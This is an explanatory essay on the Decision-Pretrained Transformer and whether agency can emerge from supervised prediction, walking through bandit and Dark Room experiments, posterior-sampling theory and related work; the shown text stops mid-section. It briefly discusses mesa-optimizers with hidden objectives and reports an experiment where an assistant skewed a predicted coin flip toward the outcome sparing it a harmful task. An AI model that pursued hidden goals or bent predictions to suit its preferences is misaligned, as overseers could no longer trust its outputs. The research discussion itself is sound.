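# Supervised decision pretraining as evidence that agency can emerge from prediction

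## What is the dispute about prediction and agency?

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network that learns to predict the best action in a decision problem from a record of earlier actions and their results. When its predictions were carried out as actions in problems new to it, the DPT tried several options, and its choices improved as results came in. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for doing so. The result bears on a long-running disagreement in AI safety about whether a system that only learns to predict can become an agent, which roughly means a system that picks its outputs for their effects.

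### Learning to predict

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of items and computes a probability for each item that might come next. The large language models behind chatbots are transformers. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The essay *Simulators*, which is about models of this kind, shows how the sentence "The answer is a question" becomes a series of training exercises. Given "The", the target is "answer"; given "The answer", the target is "is"; and so on to the end of the sentence.

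Each exercise is supervised learning. The model receives an input and the correct output, and training adjusts the weights to make that output more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. For example, if the input is "The answer is a" and the correct output is "question", a probability of 0.5 for "question" gives a penalty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3.0.

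A training goal of this sort is a prediction objective. The score depends only on how much probability the model gave to the recorded target, not on what would happen if somebody read the output or acted on it. The target was in the file before the model computed anything, and the next exercise comes from the same file whatever the model answers.

### Learning to act

Reinforcement learning does not need correct outputs to copy. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, which is formally a function from what the system observes to a probability for each action. For a doctor, the reward might be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and a simple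 policy would be to give one drug to patients under sixty and another to everyone else.

The doctor sees only how patients respond to the treatment they got, not how they would have responded to another. The multi-armed bandit problem isolates this difficulty. Its name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that picks one headline, or "arm", for each visitor and earns a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A site that always shows the same headline gets no data on whether another would do better, so it has to use some visits for exploration (choosing an option to learn about it) and the rest for exploitation (choosing whatever looks best so far).

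*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-armed example of what happens without exploration. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy player tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 gives 0. Arm 2 then has an average of 0 against 1/2 for arm 1, so the player never pulls arm 2 again.

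Regret is the reward a player loses by not taking the best action from the start. The stuck player loses an average of 1/4 per round, or about 250 after a thousand rounds, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate for as long as play continues. Pulling a random arm now and then is enough to keep a player from getting stuck. Better methods assume that arms with few trials may be better than their results so far suggest. Their regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds only about doubles it.

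Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy player's failure to partial feedback. The greedy rule would work well enough if every round revealed the rewards from both arms. In a bandit, unlike in supervised learning, the learner's choices determine which data it gets, so being good at prediction does not obviously make it good at deciding.

In a bandit, pulling an arm doesn't change the next round. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, which actions can change. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Lee and colleagues use an MDP called Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid with a goal on one square. The state is the square where the system stands, the actions move it around, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Each possible goal square makes a different task, and the tasks look identical until the system finds the reward, so a system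 that doesn't know where the goal is has to search. The optimal policy is to walk straight to the goal without searching, as a system that already knew its location would.

### Learning within the input

Training changes a transformer's behaviour by changing its weights, but examples in the input, or context, can also change its behaviour while the weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given the lines "sea: mer" and "bread: pain", followed by "dog:", will probably continue with "chien", although the input contains no instruction to translate into French.

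The same thing can happen with decisions, where the context is a record of states, actions and rewards from the current task, and the output is an action. Moeini and colleagues call this behaviour in-context reinforcement learning. Its visible sign is that performance improves as the record grows. As *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out, the weights do not change, so any adjustment must come from the network's computation on the new context.

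How the network acquired that ability matters here. Moeini and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing it. In reinforcement pretraining, developers train the network with reward across many tasks. If it ends up exploring, this is easily explained, because exploration earned reward and training reinforced it. In supervised pretraining, the network only learns to predict actions, but the data may still contain exploration for it to copy. For instance, a method called Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to continue the full histories of other learning programs, which contain plenty of exploration because they run from clumsy early attempts to competent late ones.

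### Two views of a predictor

Some researchers hold that a model trained only to predict has no goals of its own. *Simulators* argues that nobody samples a language model's outputs during training, lets them take effect in the world and scores the effects, so training never favours one set of weights over another because of what the model's outputs caused. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the model to form preferences about consequences. The model can write an ambitious villain's part as readily as the villain's downfall. On this view, the model is a simulator that generates the behaviour of many possible agents without being one itself.

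Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a recent, more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a predictor can forecast what agents will do, and even the effects of its own published forecasts, without choosing forecasts to influence events. This requires that the effects of deploying its predictions never feed back into training. The argument covers a predictor of their own design, which records human statements as claims somebody made rather than as text to continue. They are less confident about ordinary language models, because they think pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives.

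Others hold that good enough prediction can produce goal-directed systems in several ways. The simplest is imitation. If a model accurately predicts what a goal-seeking person would do next, and a program carries out each prediction, the combined system acts roughly as that person would. A more speculative possibility is that training produces a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Forecasts can also change what they predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses this problem even though it defends non-agentic predictors. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a prediction that the bank is sound may keep depositors calm. Either forecast would then be correct once published, so accuracy alone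 gives no basis for choosing between them.

The two camps are partly discussing different things. The argument from training concerns what the training objective selects for, while the argument from imitation concerns what a finished system does after someone connects it to the world. Two people could accept both arguments and still disagree about where the goal is.

Today's chat assistants are poor evidence on the matter because their developers have trained them further after the prediction stage, partly by reinforcing preferred answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given a passage where a user is about to flip a coin. One outcome leads to a harmless task and the other to a harmful task that the assistant prefers to avoid. The model had to continue the user's text, so it was in effect predicting the coin. In one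 version, where heads led to the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model, which had learned only to predict text, typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. One test cannot establish that base models lack goals, but this one shows that it is risky to infer the effects of prediction from the behaviour of a finished assistant.

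### Why the DPT looks like a test case

A better test would use a system trained only to predict, in a setting where pursuit of a goal is easy to measure. The DPT seems to meet both conditions. Its outputs are actions, so we can measure how well it does by running it in a new task and adding up the reward. During training it only assigns probabilities to recorded targets, so it makes no choices that could be rewarded.

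Each of the DPT's training labels is an optimal action, computed by someone who knows the task and its best policy. In a bandit the label is the best arm, and in Dark Room it is the next step towards the goal. Someone who knows the task doesn't need to explore it, so no label is an action taken to gather information. Yet Lee and colleagues found that on five-armed bandits the DPT's regret matched that of standard algorithms designed to explore. They remark that it was not obvious beforehand that predicting optimal actions would lead to good decisions in an unknown task.

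The setting is also small enough to analyse. Because Lee and colleagues chose the distribution of training tasks, researchers can work out what an ideal predictor would output and compare the trained model with it, which they can't do for internet text.

The test is not entirely clean, though. Computing an optimal-action label requires knowing which actions lead to reward, so information about reward enters the training data through the labels. The experimenters also supply the loop that executes each prediction and adds the result to the context. Lee and colleagues list the need for optimal actions as a limitation. They found that actions from another trained system could replace optimal ones with slightly worse performance, and they leave open what their findings imply for existing large models trained on general data.

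### Four claims

"Agency can emerge from prediction" can mean several things, and it is easy to take evidence for a weaker reading as evidence for a stronger one. The rest of the discussion therefore separates four claims, from weakest to strongest.

1. A model trained only by prediction can earn high reward in new tasks when its predictions are executed.
2. It can adapt toward reward in ways that its training data did not demonstrate.
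3. It selects actions because they serve reward or information, including actions it was never given as targets.
4. The same would arise from predicting ordinary human data, with no labels chosen for optimality.

Claim 1 concerns only performance. Researchers can test it in Dark Room by withholding some goal squares from training, running the model on those squares and measuring the reward. Any method of earning the reward counts, so a network that had simply copied a sensible search pattern from its data would pass.

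Testing claim 2 requires comparing the transformer's choices with its training data. A transformer that reproduces another program's learning histories could satisfy claim 1 by copying, which would not support claim 2. Lower regret than the program that generated the data, or a pattern of exploration that appears nowhere in the data, would be better evidence. In a varied set of bandit tasks, every arm is the correct label somewhere, so the data demonstrate each single action. But they may not demonstrate a sensible sequence of choices by someone who does not yet know which arm is best.

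Claim 3 raises the question of why the model acts as it does. Suppose it pulls an arm that it has hardly tried. It may do so because that arm has a fair chance of being the correct label, in which case any information gained is a by-product, or because the pull would be informative. The two can look the same from outside, but adding an extra arm to the bandit would help distinguish them. This arm never gives a reward, but pulling it shows which of the other arms is best. It is never the optimal action for someone who knows the task, so it never appears as a label. A system that chose actions for their information would have good reason to pull it early on.

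Claim 4 extends the result to the ordinary text that language models train on, where nobody has computed the best action. People write with many different aims, and *Simulators* notes that the agents in such text seldom act optimally for their goals and that these goals conflict from one passage to the next. Someone could accept the first three claims for the DPT and still reject this one, arguing that optimal labels supplied something that ordinary text does not. Settling this claim requires evidence from models trained on ordinary text.

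## How was the model trained, and what did it do?

Lee and colleagues trained a separate DPT network for each family of tasks, so the bandit network got no data from Dark Room. The networks were small even by 2023 standards. The bandit network had four layers and represented each input item with 32 numbers.

### Making the training examples

Each training example takes four steps to make. In the five-armed bandit they go as follows.

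1. Sample a task. The experimenters draw an average reward for each of the five arms at random. Suppose arm 3 comes out best, with an average of 0.9.
2. Collect a context. A program pulls arms in this bandit and records each pull with its reward. The program doesn't have to play well, and it may simply pull at random.
3. Draw a query state, which is the situation where the model must name an action. A bandit has only one state, so there is nothing to draw. In Dark Room the query state is a random square.
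4. Compute the optimal-action label. The experimenters know the five averages, so they write down "arm 3".

The context, the query state and the label go into the training set. The five averages do not, so the model has only the context to go on. If τ is the task, D the context, s the query state and a* the label, the probability of drawing a particular example is

P(τ, D, s, a*) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) × P(s) × P(a* | s, τ).

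The last factor doesn't depend on D, so once the task is fixed, the label is the same whatever the recorded player did. Even if the program in step 2 pulled arm 1 four hundred times, the label is still arm 3. Unlike a language model, which is trained to predict the next item in the record, the DPT is not trained to predict what the recorded player did next.

### The training objective

The transformer takes in the query state and the context, and computes a probability for each action. Training scores it on every prefix of the context: on the first interaction alone, then on the first two, and so on up to all n. Writing D₁, D₂ and so on for these prefixes, and M for the model's probability, the total penalty for one example is

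−[ln M(a* | s, D₁) + ln M(a* | s, D₂) + … + ln M(a* | s, Dₙ)].

Suppose the model gives arm 3 a probability of 0.2 after one pull, 0.5 after ten and 0.95 after a hundred. The penalties at those points are about 1.61, 0.69 and 0.05. The target is "arm 3" each time, even though nobody could tell from a single pull which arm is best. Lee and colleagues attribute the DPT's exploration to how such a model spreads its probabilities while the record is short. Under ideal conditions, this amounts to posterior sampling, which means picking a task at random according to current beliefs and acting optimally for it.

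The model can use the rewards that appear as numbers in its context, but the penalty doesn't include them, so training doesn't maximise reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for optimal-action labels among the stringent data requirements of such methods.

### Putting the predictions to use

Lee and colleagues used the finished network in two ways. In offline use, someone gives it a fixed record from a new task. At each state, a program carries out the action to which the network assigns the highest probability. Exploring has no benefit because the record never grows. The difficulty is avoiding actions that look good only because of a few lucky results.

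Online use starts with an empty context. The program samples an action from the model's probabilities, so an arm with a probability of 0.6 has a 60% chance of being pulled. The program adds the result, including the reward, to the context and then repeats the process. In tasks with states, such as Dark Room, it adds results only at the end of an episode, which is one run of fixed length from the starting square. The model's choices therefore depend on the current square and earlier episodes, but not on earlier steps in the same episode.

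The weights stay the same throughout, so a single pass through the network has to do what a hand-written bandit algorithm does with running averages and a rule for choosing actions.

Online use also differs from training because other programs produced the training contexts, whereas online contexts depend on the model's own choices. Lee and colleagues list this among several possible mismatches in the first version of their paper. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a problem that earlier methods and theory largely ignore, and proposes adding action sequences generated by the transformer to its training data. That might improve performance, but it would also let the model's outputs influence what it trains on, so the original DPT is the cleaner test of what prediction alone can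 produce.

### Five-armed bandits

For the basic bandit experiment, Lee and colleagues drew each arm's average reward uniformly between 0 and 1, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the reward from every pull. They made 100,000 examples, with contexts of up to 500 pulls. For each context, a program chose in advance how often to pull each arm, giving extra weight to one random arm, and did not adjust its choices to the rewards. Lee and colleagues also shuffled the order of the pulls. As a result, no training context showed a player learning from results.

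They compared the DPT with four standard methods:

- The empirical mean method picks the arm with the highest average so far. Online, it tries every arm once before doing so, like the greedy player who can get stuck.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus of √(1/n) to the average of an arm pulled n times, then picks the highest total.
- Lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts the same amount, which makes it cautious about arms with few pulls.
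- Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose one arm has averaged 0.6 over 4 pulls and another 0.8 over 100 pulls. UCB scores them at 1.1 and 0.9, so it picks the first arm, which has been tried less. LCB scores them at 0.1 and 0.7, so it picks the second. UCB suits online play, where even a disappointing pull provides information, while LCB suits a final choice based on a fixed dataset.

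In offline tests on 200 new bandits, the DPT chose clearly better arms than the empirical mean and LCB, and did about as well as Thompson sampling. The empirical mean method fails when an arm's only pull happened to give a high reward, while the DPT had learned to discount such results to some degree. LCB's poor result matters less because LCB does well when records favour good arms, and these records favoured arms at random.

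Online, the DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. The best of five such arms has an average of 5/6 and a random arm has an average of 1/2, so pulling at random would give a regret of about 167 over 500 pulls. Lee and colleagues' chart of final regrets ends at 30. Thompson sampling received the correct noise level and the correct mean and variance of the arms' averages, while the DPT had to learn such facts from its training examples.

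The DPT also still performed well with rewards unlike those in training. These included rewards whose noise had a standard deviation of 0 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, and rewards that were always either 0 or 1, such as whether a reader clicks on a headline.

These results support claim 1, that a model trained only by prediction can earn high reward in new tasks, and claim 2, that it can adapt in ways its data did not demonstrate. The actions in the contexts were chosen without regard to reward, and the labels came from a source that already knew the best arm. Neither contains an example of trying several arms and then settling on the best one, yet the DPT did this about as well as algorithms designed for it.

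The match with Thompson sampling now looks less exact than it did in 2023. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the two on Gaussian bandits, using the DPT's original default settings. This affects the explanation of the behaviour more than the two claims, neither of which requires the DPT to match Thompson sampling exactly.

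### Bandits with a hidden structure

In the basic bandit, the reward from one arm gives no information about the other arms. Lee and colleagues also tried linear bandits, in which it does. For example, a news site might rate each headline for humour and for sport, while its readers' tastes for humour and sport differ from day to day. A headline's average reward is its humour rating times the taste for humour, plus its sport rating times the taste for sport. If a headline is rated 0.5 for humour and 1 for sport, and that day's tastes are 0.4 for humour and 0.2 for sport, its average reward is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. The response to one sports headline is evidence about every other sports headline, and a player who knows the ratings has only two numbers to learn each day, however many headlines there are.

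The experiment had ten arms with two ratings each. The ratings stayed the same across tasks while the tastes changed. LinUCB, a relative of UCB, receives the ratings and uses them. Its regret over K pulls grows roughly as d√K, where d is the number of ratings per arm, and doesn't depend on the number of arms. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats the arms as unrelated, so it has to learn about each one separately.

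Lee and colleagues collected a million training contexts of 200 pulls each by running ordinary Thompson sampling. The DPT received only the arm and reward for each pull, not the ratings. On 200 new tasks, its online regret was nearly as low as LinUCB's and much lower than that of Thompson sampling, which had produced its contexts.

This experiment is the best evidence for claim 2. The contexts contained competent exploration, so a transformer could have earned a decent reward by imitating them, but its regret would have been roughly that of Thompson sampling. The DPT chose better than that, so it must have picked up the relation between the arms and used it.

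The DPT went beyond the behaviour in its training data, but the data contained the information it needed to do so. The labels came from the true averages, and across a million examples they show which arms tend to be best under which patterns of reward. The DPT also had to learn only one fixed set of ten arms, since the ratings never changed.

### Two earlier methods

In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues compared the DPT with two earlier ways of training a network to adapt in context. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these, Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict the next action in another program's recorded learning history. Because the recorded program keeps improving, an accurate prediction is on average a slightly better action than the ones before it. The trained transformer improved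 in new tasks with its weights fixed, and needed less experience than the original program. It needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal, because shorter contexts show too little of the improvement. When Laskin and colleagues trained on expert play alone, the transformer failed to explore in most settings. These results bear mainly on claim 1.

The other method trains on reward directly. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, plays several episodes of the same task in a row. Its state carries over between episodes and is reset when the task changes. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes, so training can favor exploration that lowers reward in the first episode but raises it more in later ones. On five-armed bandits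 with 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 78.7, against 74.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random play. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, less than the 463.7 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. Duan and colleagues then trained the same type of network by supervised learning to copy the Gittins method's play, and it performed as well as that method. So by 2016 a network could explore well after prediction training alone if its data showed good exploration, whereas the DPT did not need such data in the basic bandit.

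### Finding a goal in the dark

Lee and colleagues used 80 of Dark Room's 100 squares as training goals and kept the other 20 for testing. Each training context was a record of 100 random steps. The labels followed the rule of moving up or down until level with the goal, then left or right until on it. An episode lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step spent on the goal. Test episodes start in the corner, which is nine steps on average from the grid's squares, so a player who knew the goal's location would score a little over 90 on average.

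In the offline test with held-out goals, the records of random play had an average total reward of only 1.1, but the DPT earned 61.5 when given them. When a record included a step onto the goal, the DPT walked straight there. Some random records must have missed the goal altogether and so showed only where it wasn't, which probably accounts for much of the shortfall from 90. With expert records, the DPT was nearly optimal. Algorithm Distillation also did well with expert records but did worse than the DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues explain that it learns to play somewhat better than the record it is given, which is still poor when the record is random.

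In the online tests, the DPT had 40 episodes per task and started with no recorded interactions. On average it solved the tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that starts each task from scratch, made no significant progress.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. PPO can learn a Dark Room task in about 100,000 steps, but 40 episodes allow only 4,000, so its failure mainly shows how much pretraining helps. RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes, and its score is what it had reached after those four. Algorithm Distillation was tested with a context of 100 steps, or one episode. Given Laskin and colleagues' finding about context length, a longer context might have narrowed the gap. The DPT's labels were also chosen with knowledge of the goal, an advantage Algorithm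 Distillation lacked, although a DPT variant trained on data from PPO still did better.

The DPT earned high reward on goals that had never appeared in training, which is the relevant test of Claim 1, regardless of which method performed best. But the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. The room, the moves and the reward rule stayed the same, and the held-out goals lay among the training goals.

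In a variant of the experiment, the goal stayed in one corner, but the effects of the actions were shuffled, so that "left" might move the player up. The DPT had to infer from the context what each action did, rather than where the reward was. Given a record of 100 steps, it found the optimal policy in all 20 new shufflings, with a return of 83. Online, it was nearly optimal after a single episode.

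For claim 2, the Dark Room results are suggestive but harder to interpret than the bandit results. The contexts were random walks and the labels were direct routes, so the data didn't demonstrate a search for a hidden goal. But a player could score well across 40 episodes without searching cleverly, by wandering until it happened to cross the goal and then walking straight there in every later episode. The offline test shows that the DPT could do the second part. The online returns show that it found the goals fairly quickly, but not how good its search was.

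### Images and unfamiliar paths

Miniworld tests whether the method works when the input is an image instead of a grid position. The player stands in a simulated three-dimensional room with a box of a different colour in each corner. It sees 25-by-25-pixel images and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns a reward of 1 for each step spent near the box of the target colour. Lee and colleagues trained on 60,000 contexts of 50 steps each. The DPT did well offline with both random and expert records, and online it learned more efficiently than Algorithm Distillation and RL².

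Miniworld has only four possible tasks, one per colour, and all of them appeared in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about claim 1, which concerns new tasks. It does show that the network could work out from rewards which of the four tasks it faced, even with images as input. *Vintix II* (2026) scales the method up to 209 training tasks and tests it on 46 unseen ones.

The last experiment tested stitching, which means joining parts of recorded routes into a new one. Lee and colleagues made a version of Dark Room with three possible goals and trained the DPT on expert demonstrations for two of them. At test time the goal was the third, but the context still contained only demonstrations for the other two. The DPT produced an optimal path to the third goal.

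The model took a path that no demonstrator had walked, which is the kind of behaviour claim 2 describes. Copying either demonstration from start to finish would have led to the wrong square. But Lee and colleagues illustrate the result with a single path and give no success rate, so it adds little evidence beyond the linear bandit results.

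## Why does predicting the best action produce exploration?

As Lee and colleagues argue, the DPT explores in the basic bandit because it spreads its probabilities across actions while the record is short, and the training penalty determines that spread. The DPT had no example of exploration to copy in this setting.

### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose the same short record turns up many times in training. The copies come from different bandits, so their labels differ. Arm 1 is the label in 70% of them and arm 2 in the other 30%. The model receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same probabilities. If it gives arm 1 a probability of 0.99 and arm 2 a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 when the label is arm 1 and 4.61 when it is arm 2, which averages 1.39. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the average penalty is 0.61, the lowest average any split can give.

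This holds in general. Let q(a) be the probability that action a is the label, given the record, and let p(a) be the model's probability for a. The average penalty is

−Σ q(a) ln p(a) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) + Σ q(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model outputs exactly q.

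In the DPT's data the label is the optimal action, so q(a) is the probability that a is optimal, given the record D. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior, which is how often the task occurs in training, by the probability of the recorded results in that task, then rescales the products to sum to 1. This gives the posterior P(τ | D), the probability of each task τ given D. Summing P(τ | D) over the tasks in which a is optimal gives q(a).

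Posterior sampling draws a task from the same posterior and takes the best action for that task. It takes action a whenever a is best in the drawn task, which happens with probability q(a). Drawing an action from the ideal predictor's output is therefore equivalent to posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the DPT as implicitly forming a posterior, drawing a task and following that task's best policy. The network doesn't have to carry out these steps internally, because the argument only requires its final probabilities to match q.

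### A worked example

In a simple example, two tasks are equally likely. In the first, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. In the second, these probabilities are swapped.

With an empty record, the ideal predictor gives each arm a probability of 0.5. Suppose the program pulls A and gets a reward. The task in which A is better had a prior probability of 0.5 and produces this result with probability 0.8, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the other task, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability of choosing A next is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. After a second reward from A, the products are 0.32 and 0.02, and the probability rises to 0.94. If the second pull of A had given no reward, the probability would have fallen back to 0.5.

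Choosing the wrong arm reduces the reward by 0.6 on average. The chance of choosing it is 0.5 on the first pull, 0.32 on the second and about 0.24 on the third. Exploration decreases as evidence accumulates, without anyone setting a schedule for it.

A greedy player would also do well here, because pulling either arm gives equal information about both. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a harder case, in which one arm is known to pay half the time and the other pays either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the uncertain arm pays nothing on its first pull. The probability that it is the better arm falls to 0.25 and its expected reward to 0.375, so a greedy player pulls only the known arm from then on.

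The ideal predictor still gives the uncertain arm a probability of 0.25, so the program will return to it after about four rounds on average. This is how the DPT can avoid getting stuck like the greedy player, but it only works if the program samples actions from the predicted probabilities. If the program always took the most probable action, as it does in offline use, it would stay with the known arm forever. The exploration therefore comes from both the network's predictions and the sampling rule, which the experimenters wrote.

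### The theorem and its conditions

Lee and colleagues state the equivalence as a theorem. If posterior sampling uses the distribution of training tasks as its prior, then for any task and any earlier record, each possible sequence of states and actions is as likely under posterior sampling as under the ideal model.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the model must fit the training distribution exactly, so that its probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities for every input. Second, training must cover every kind of record the model may be given. If no training context included a pull of arm 5, for example, nothing in training would determine how the model should respond to a reward from arm 5.

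The third condition is that the contexts are compliant. A context is compliant if the policy that chose its actions used only the visible history and no private information about the task. Pulling arms at random meets this condition, and so does Thompson sampling.

Compliance matters because the record contains actions as well as rewards, and in principle both could be evidence about the task. In a bandit, the posterior is proportional to

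P(τ) × [product of P(reward | arm, τ) over all pulls] × [product of P(arm | earlier record) over all pulls].

When the context is compliant, the player's choices did not depend on which task it was, so the last product is the same for every task. The action probabilities therefore cancel when the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the two-armed example, suppose the recorded player pulls A 90% of the time in both tasks, and the record shows one rewarded pull of A. The scores are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the probability that A is better is 0.8. If the player pulls A only 10% of the time, the scores are 0.04 and 0.01, and the probability is still 0.8. The probability would be different if the player already knew the better arm and favoured it, because the choice of A would then also be evidence that A is better.

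Lee and colleagues also conclude from the cancellation that two sets of compliant contexts covering the same records lead to the same ideal model, even if one comes from random play and the other from a good algorithm. This fits the linear bandit experiment, where the DPT outperformed the method that produced its contexts. The DPT got its effective prior from the training tasks, in which the arms were related. For a similar setting with d ratings per arm, Lee and colleagues prove that the ideal model's regret over K pulls grows no faster than roughly d√K, the same rate as LinUCB's.

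The cancellation also applies to records the model produces itself. In online use, the context consists of the model's own earlier pulls, which depend only on the visible record and on chance. The right prediction for a given record is therefore the same whether the model or a random program produced it. Wang and colleagues make the equivalent point that changing what chooses the recorded actions changes how often each record appears, but not the best prediction for it.

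An imperfect model has no such protection, because it may be accurate on common training records and poor on the ones its own play produces. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) prove a bound on how much reward a trained transformer can lose compared with the ideal predictor. The bound shrinks as the number of training records grows, but it contains a factor for how much the ideal predictor's play differs from the play in the training contexts. Suppose the contexts come from uniformly random pulls of five arms, while the ideal predictor has settled on one arm. The measure of difference inside that factor then grows fivefold every round, reaching nearly ten million after ten rounds. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound. Still, the theory doesn't guarantee that a network trained on a realistic amount of data will match posterior sampling, so tests on trained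 models, such as those by Chen and colleagues, are needed.

### Tasks with states

For bandits, the theorem applies to the DPT as originally trained, but Lee and colleagues had to change the training to prove it for tasks such as Dark Room.

For example, suppose a player starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be five squares to the left or five squares to the right. With posterior sampling, the player draws one of the two goals at the start of the episode and walks straight there in five steps. The original DPT draws a new action at every square, and its context doesn't change until the episode ends, so each step is equally likely to go left or right. The player wanders back and forth, taking 25 steps on average to reach either end.

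In the modified version, the input also includes the squares visited so far in the current episode and the actions taken there. During training, these actions are all optimal. If the player's first step was to the left, the model predicts the optimal next action given that "left" was optimal at the start. Left can only have been optimal if the goal is on the left, so the player keeps going.

For this version, Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over K episodes grows no faster than about C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in training. But their Dark Room experiments used the original version of DPT, which they describe as a convenient approximation, so the theorem helps to explain those results but doesn't strictly cover them.

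### Does the model explore in order to learn?

The explanation so far gives no value to information. If this is right, a perfect predictor could still fail to explore in a problem where acting on the most accurate prediction yields no information.

Wang and colleagues construct such problems by changing the penalty. When actions can be any number, as prices can, a model can output a single number and training can penalise its squared distance from the optimal action. The best prediction is then the posterior average of the optimal actions. If training penalises the absolute distance instead, the best prediction is the posterior median.

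In their pricing example, a shop faces one of two equally likely markets. Average sales are 2 − price in the first market and 0.8 − 0.2 × price in the second, with random noise added in both. Revenue is highest at a price of 1 in the first market and 2 in the second, so the best prediction under squared error is 1.5. At that price, average sales are 0.5 in both markets, so the sales figures don't help the model tell them apart. The posterior stays at one half each, and the model keeps predicting 1.5. In every round, the shop earns on average 0.25 less than it would at the best price in the first market, or 0.05 less in the second.

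This example is part of the proof of the paper's Proposition 4.3, which states that in some pricing and linear bandit problems, the best predictor under squared error has regret that grows in proportion to time. Given the predictor's record, 1.5 minimizes expected squared error every time, but acting on that answer never produces a record that would allow a better one.

Now suppose the shop chooses from a list of prices and the model learns with the DPT's usual penalty. The ideal predictor starts with the same beliefs about the market, but it gives prices of 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. At either price, average sales differ by 0.4 between the markets, so the shop gradually finds out which market it is in. The only differences from the earlier case are that the model outputs a distribution and the program draws from it. Wang and colleagues note that this built-in randomness protects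 the DPT in problems with a fixed list of actions. Their result is therefore an objection to the idea that accurate prediction of optimal actions leads to exploration on its own, but not to the DPT's bandit scores.

They did not see this growth in regret in their own experiments, even with numerical actions. Their Proposition 4.4 offers the explanation that a trained model is not quite ideal, and its errors can produce exploration. In the pricing example, suppose the model is off by 0.1 and the shop charges 1.6. Average sales now differ by 0.08 between the markets. At first, each round provides only about a twenty-fifth of the information that a price of 1 or 2 would, but that is enough to start moving the posterior away from one half.

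The proposition makes this precise for a finite number of possible tasks, k. Suppose that the model's errors cost at most Δ₁ in reward per round compared with the ideal predictor, and that the result of every action provides at least Δ₂ of information, measured by KL divergence, for telling the true task from each alternative. Over T rounds, regret is then at most of the order of

Δ₁ × T + (ln k)/Δ₂.

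Larger errors can speed up learning, which shrinks the second term, but they keep adding to the first term for as long as play continues. Wang and colleagues call this model largely simplified, but it shows that exploration can be useful even when it comes from errors that are not aimed at anything.

### An arm that is never the right answer

Pricing under squared error is quite different from the DPT, but the same question arises with the DPT's own penalty in the bandit with an extra arm, suggested earlier as a test of claim 3. In this version, one of ten ordinary arms pays 1 every time and the others pay 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. An eleventh arm pays i/100 when arm i is the good one, so a payoff of 0.07 means the good arm is arm 7. One pull of this revealing arm identifies the task.

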